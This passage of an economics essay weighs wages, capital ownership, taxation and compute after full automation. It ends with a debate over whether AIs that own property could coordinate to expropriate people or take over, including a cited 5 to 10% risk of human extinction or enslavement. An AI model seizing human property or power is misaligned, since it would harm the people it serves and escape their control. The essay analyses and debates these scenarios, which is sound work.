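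Even the 64% figure is doubtful, because different versions of the formula can fit today's economy equally well and still give very different wages after full automation. Philip Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, made this criticism in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, posted in February 2025, and called the calculation "misguided". Korinek seems to have accepted at least part of the criticism, since it also appears in his revised survey with Trammell.

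### When would wages fall?

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter The Roots of Progress, replied to Barnett within a week in *The future of humanity is in management*. He asked why Barnett counts AI as labor when it is a machine, and machines have raised wages throughout the industrial era. He expects automation to come unevenly, replacing call center workers soon but not doctors for a long time. Meanwhile, he expects other workers to move up to managing teams of AI agents.

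That plausibly describes the transition, but not where it ends, because AGI in Barnett's sense can manage too. Crawford also finds it absurd to worry about wages in a civilization that has reached the physical limits of technology, since it could meet everyone's needs. Barnett might well agree, because he never predicted that people would starve. They disagree there about who gets the output, which wages alone don't determine.

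Trammell treats robots as capital, as Crawford wants, and finds that wages can still rise or fall. If doubling labor and capital doubles output, robots with human skills are like immigrants with the same skills as the local population. Once investors have built enough equipment for everyone, wages return to their earlier level. In this simple setting, wages fall only if the economy has decreasing returns to scale and machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people.

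Barnett commented that these were almost exactly the conditions in his own article. Another reader was puzzled because Barnett had made very low wages sound fairly likely, while Trammell had made even falling wages sound like an odd special case. Barnett answered that he finds the conditions plausible. Trammell said he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because wages can also fall in a way that Barnett hadn't emphasized.

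Wages can also fall if investors move capital away from the tools people use. Suppose robots can produce goods alone, while people need equipment to produce them. As robots improve, an investor earns more by buying another robot than by replacing a worker's aging truck. People end up with worse equipment and lower pay, even if land is plentiful. In Trammell and Korinek's version, if equipment has a one-third share in the human sector, a tenfold improvement in robots cuts wages by 68%. A 400-fold improvement would reduce a wage of 20 times subsistence to subsistence. Technology that helps human workers can prevent this if it improves at least half as fast as the robots.

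The survey also casts doubt on Barnett's hope that innovation will hold wages up for a while. If land is fixed and AI substitutes perfectly for people, better technology makes new machines more profitable, so investors build more of them until the return falls back to what savers demand. Wages stagnate even as technology improves. In the worked example, the 26% productivity gain would cancel the fall in wages only until investors had added more AI workers.

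### Would people still pay for people?

All of this assumes that customers don't care who does the work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that they often do. He expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where a human's involvement is part of what people are buying, and compares this to the move of 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. The sector could include more than performers. A doctor, for example, could leave all the paperwork to AI and still earn a living by delivering diagnoses and supporting patients.

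On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a one-of-a-kind print much more highly if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print's value fell a lot, while the AI print's didn't change. Imas takes this as evidence that people want a connection with a particular artist. If so, the premium for human work may help tutors and nurses more than workers who make identical goods by hand.

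Trammell took the idea further in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He describes consumers who get at most ten units of satisfaction from everything machines make and at most one from human services. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, each doubling of their quantity cuts the value of an additional good by more than half. So spending on them falls relative to spending on human services, and the labor share eventually approaches 100%.

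He doesn't expect this to happen, because machines will also invent new things to buy. A medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Original Coca-Cola had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has under a fifth today, because companies kept introducing other drinks.

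But Trammell's prediction is about the labor share, and a small labor share may be enough to live on. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are just under 0.6% of GDP. If that share held while output grew a hundredfold, the sector would pay about as much in wages as the entire American workforce earns today. With wages starting at 20 times subsistence, a twentieth of that total would keep average pay at subsistence, as long as food and housing didn't become more expensive.

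Many people could still earn much less than the average, because a few stars might take most of the money, as they often do in music and sport. Forethought's essay also describes how demand for human workers could disappear. Watching a human performer takes time, and if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not want to spend an evening at a concert even when the ticket is free.

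## Who would own the output once human labor loses its value?

Even if wages collapse, somebody receives the income from what the machines produce. While still at Epoch, Besiroglu suggested in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that people would earn rents on data centers, chip factories and the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, "as long as humans own some of that". He thought inequality could rise because wealthier people already get a larger share of their income from capital.

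In January 2025 Barnett added government welfare and charity as possible sources of income, which he found especially promising if AI systems continue to support human well-being. But he didn't rule out that people would eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and with wages below subsistence, they couldn't earn it back.

Nine months later the founders sounded more confident. In *Life after work*, Barnett and colleagues argue that even a little capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They expect welfare spending to keep growing, and think the rich are too weak politically to stop it. They concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider this risk "quite small" for citizens of high-income democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

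### Children and Qataris

Their main historical precedent is child labor. Farm children as young as five once worked because their families couldn't afford to let them play. Then reapers, steel plows and combine harvesters raised output per hour. Families stopped needing the children's earnings, and countries built schools and outlawed child labor. Barnett and colleagues expect adult work to decline in the same way, until the law perhaps treats it as superfluous or even inhumane.

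But children could stop working because machines made their parents' work more valuable, and the parents supported them. After full automation, nobody in the household would have valuable work. The precedent shows that societies will support people who produce nothing, but those people had working relatives who could vote, and the children grew up to be workers themselves.

Qatar is a closer match. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, and citizens, the other 6%, get minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues want us to imagine humanity as the citizens and trillions of AIs as the migrants. But much of Qatar's wealth comes from natural gas owned by the state, and Qataris run the state. They control the police and the border, and can deport a migrant who demands a share. Under full automation, AIs would also do the work of police and soldiers.

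### Where the $150,000 comes from

Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the Social Security retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

The arithmetic works if nearly all the new revenue goes to these payments. Federal revenue was about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. Ten times that, minus what the government spent on other things, is roughly $165,000 for each of 267 million adults.

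The assumption about revenue is the doubtful step. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income taxes brought in 49% of federal revenue that year, payroll taxes 35% and corporate income taxes 11%. Payroll taxes fall on earnings from work and provide most of Social Security's funding, so the program in the example would lose its main source of money.

This lowers the estimate less than one might expect. If about two thirds of income tax comes from wages, the government collects around 18 cents per dollar of wages and 12 cents per dollar of other income. Taxing an economy ten times as large at 12 cents per dollar would raise about seven times today's revenue, still enough to pay each adult about $110,000. The true figure would probably be lower, because AI chips wear out fast and owners can deduct that loss from their taxable profits. Even so, a government could support everyone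 if it held the rate at 12 cents, though it is less clear that it could do so.

### How small is a small holding?

Barnett and colleagues also rely on private wealth, since most families own a home or a retirement portfolio. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports who owned American public stocks in 2023. The last column of the table shows what each group would receive if GDP rose tenfold and all of it went to stockholders in those proportions, before taxes and reinvestment.

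| Americans, by wealth | Share of stocks | Average income per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | $59 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $4.7 million |
| Next 40% | 6% | $163,000 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | $22,000 |

This supports the founders' case more than the ownership shares suggest. People in the bottom half would receive, on average, more than a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays. But 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022, so a tenfold increase would give them nothing from stocks. About a quarter have no net wealth.

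Real estate is about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost useless to an automated economy. The land itself is worth little, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's value comes from the building and from being near people and jobs.

They also expect ownership to become more concentrated. When the rich accumulate capital today, they run short of workers to use it, which raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Once machines can do the work, this limit on inequality disappears. The rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so their share of wealth would keep growing. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers, and the share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

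If one fortune grows by 30% a year and another by 20%, the ratio between them increases elevenfold in 30 years. The slower-growing fortune still multiplies more than 200 times over the same period. Trammell and Patel are therefore mostly describing relative poverty, and someone with a modest index fund could fall too far behind to catch up and still live very well.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. Like Imas, he also thinks people will keep paying for human company and human art.

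Even when goods are abundant, a person with no income can't buy cheap food unless somebody gives them the money. Anton Leicht adds in *AI & Jobs* that growing wealth hasn't always made an old standard of living easy to buy. For example, a coal miner's standard of living in 1900 should cost very little now, but nobody sells it.

### Taxing something that can leave

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with special attention to large inheritances. They see one advantage over redistribution today, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But growth would depend on saving, so a tax that discouraged saving would slow growth.

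The larger problem is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she reinvests all her returns in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes her around a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country. If it earns 100%, it takes less than a year. Factories that need no workers can also be built almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes, but a country that refused could attract so much capital that it soon outgrew those trying to punish it.

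Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel say a tax on natural resources wouldn't limit inequality, because resources earn only about 5% of income. The tax might still fund a decent minimum income. In a US economy ten times larger, 5% of output would be about $54,000 per adult, though the government would have to take all income from natural resources to raise that much.

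The mobility of capital also weakens the founders' claim that the rich have little political power, because the rich can influence a government without winning elections if it fears that their money will leave. Barnett and colleagues point out that campaign spending has only small effects on votes, and that the rich would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago if they could. But most countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to how easily capital moves.

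### Voters nobody needs

Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% now. Barnett and colleagues expect it to keep rising. But throughout that period, employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers, and those people could refuse to work or fight.

In a direct reply to Mechanize, Leicht says he thinks redistribution would survive full automation for a while out of habit, then slowly decay. Taxpayers today can imagine losing their own jobs, so welfare feels partly like shared insurance. The few people who still mattered in an automated economy wouldn't share that worry, and might come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Once welfare cuts began, the people who lost out couldn't strike to reverse them.

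Leicht cites the American cuts to USAID, the foreign aid agency, as evidence that people can lose support even when it costs little to provide. But unlike Americans on Social Security, the people who lost that aid couldn't vote in the United States, so the cuts are better evidence about the prospects of poor people abroad than about those of American pensioners. Leicht also concedes that welfare kept growing while armies became smaller and more technical, a change that should already have weakened the threat of revolt.

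Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think people might keep political power without being necessary for production, but only if societies work at it, just as people who stopped doing physical labor had to start going to the gym to stay fit.

This is in tension with the founders' belief that the future is already written, because governments can still choose tax rates even if technology follows a fixed path. If people without wages would depend on good tax law, and perhaps on a treaty, governments need time to agree on these while workers still have leverage, which is a reason to delay automation. Leicht would rather speed up institutions than stop AI, but he wants automation to go no faster than institutions can adapt.

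### Does compute collect the income?

Besiroglu's examples of capital all belong to the supply chain for compute, but owning a share of that supply chain might not make up for lost wages. If AI hardware grows faster than other capital, as in Barnett's short-run argument, the earnings of AI workers crash along with human wages.

In the earlier wage example, where AI multiplies the workforce by ten and other capital stays fixed, each factory earns four times as much while each worker's pay falls by 60%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, pay falls further, and the entire enlarged workforce earns less than half of what the original workers did. So if wages collapsed this way, an investor who owned railways would do well, while one who had bought only chips would do badly.

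Investors would presumably stop buying chips before that point, and old chips wear out within years. Over time, compute should earn roughly what it costs to build plus a normal return. Larger gains would go to the owners of assets that investors can't quickly reproduce. For a while those might be lithography machines, which Besiroglu notes only one company makes. In Barnett's account of the long run, they are land and energy.

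Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, shows how abruptly income can shift from one group of owners to another. His model has a stock of problems worth solving and a stock of compute. If there are more problems than compute can handle, the owners of compute receive everything an AI produces working alone. If there is more compute than problems, some machines sit idle, the price of compute falls to zero, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. In practice those owners might be companies with customers, data or licenses. This requires AI that works without people; if every task still needs a person, as in radiology, the income goes to labor.

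Businesses can avoid a glut of compute by creating new problems for AI to solve. They have to specify each job, supply the data and check the result. Suppose an AI produces $80 of value per task on average. If this work costs $30 per task, businesses keep adding tasks until compute is scarce, and its owners earn the remaining $50. If the work costs $80 or more, nobody adds tasks and the owners earn nothing. The owners of compute therefore benefit from cheap verification and clear liability rules.

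Compute is currently scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Ownership of compute is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The companies that make the best-known models mostly rent their chips. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the median estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic used 1.2 million. Both own very little of that hardware. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

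The five big owners of AI compute are all public companies, so their stockholders ultimately own most of the world's supply. In the United States, that stock belongs mainly to the richest tenth. Some propose universal basic compute, which would give everyone a share of computing capacity. Leicht doubts this would help, because a government that could ignore people without jobs could also take their compute away.

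### Do people own the AIs?

In *Life after work*, people are a tiny elite with perhaps thousands of robots each, and they collect what the robots earn. Six months earlier, Erdil had described to Patel a different future, in which AIs do most of the work and may receive almost all of the income. He thought the AIs could probably take what people own if they coordinated, but he compared them to the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't. He thought the AIs would gain little from taking people's property and would damage the rules that help them cooperate with one another.

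Whether AIs keep their own earnings matters a great deal for the founders' promises. If they do, a government would have to tax the AIs to pay every adult $150,000, and owning stock would no longer give people a claim on most of the output.

Patel objected that the East India Company could have gone on trading with the Mughals but took over India instead. The Spanish also depended on local labor for their silver mines, but these economic ties didn't protect the people they conquered. Besiroglu answered that war is wasteful and that the two sides would more likely negotiate. Patel replied that China's settlement with Britain in the Opium Wars may have been better than more fighting, but it was worse than never having met the British.

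Erdil relied most on the behavior of current AI systems, which he thought showed no sign of wanting to take over. His argument that they would gain little from a takeover is weaker, because in Barnett's long-run scenario land is so scarce that people's share of it would be well worth taking.

In 2026, Filan interviewed Assadi, then Mechanize's chief of staff, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, refuse work and own property. People could live entirely on rents and dividends. He argues that AIs wouldn't rob them because each generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete too, and would fear setting a precedent. He also cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories, after which Russian industrial output fell by 80%.

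Filan wasn't convinced that the precedent would worry anyone. AIs could distinguish between those who still produce something and those who don't, and people would be in the second group. Assadi's reply depends on AIs expecting that they too will stop producing anything. They may never expect that if their owners or makers can keep upgrading them.

Assadi argues that total expropriation is rare even after conquest. Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. But by his own account, the Spanish kept the Aztec royals on because that made Mexico easier to govern. People who had become useless would have no similar benefit to offer.

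The Cherokee case is worse for Assadi's proposal. Under Jefferson's policy, the Cherokees took up modern farming and a government modeled on the American one. Settlers stole their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson abandoned the agreements. Assadi calls this irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. That may be true, but it didn't protect the Cherokees. He treats the near-extinction of the Tasmanians as a special case because the technological gap was enormous and they had never shared a property system with the British. The gap between people and AIs might become just as large, so his argument depends on the two sharing a property system well before then.

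Assadi also expects AIs to end up with most property regardless of the law, because they will earn higher wages than people and invest them. But if AI workers eventually earn only enough to cover their running costs, as Barnett expects, they will have nothing left to invest, and the money will go to whoever owns the chips, power plants and land.

Assadi puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His main worry is that a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of them, could outgrow the rest of the economy so quickly that it doesn't depend on anyone else for its security. He also expects smaller wars and revolutions in which some people would lose their property, but his estimate doesn't include these.
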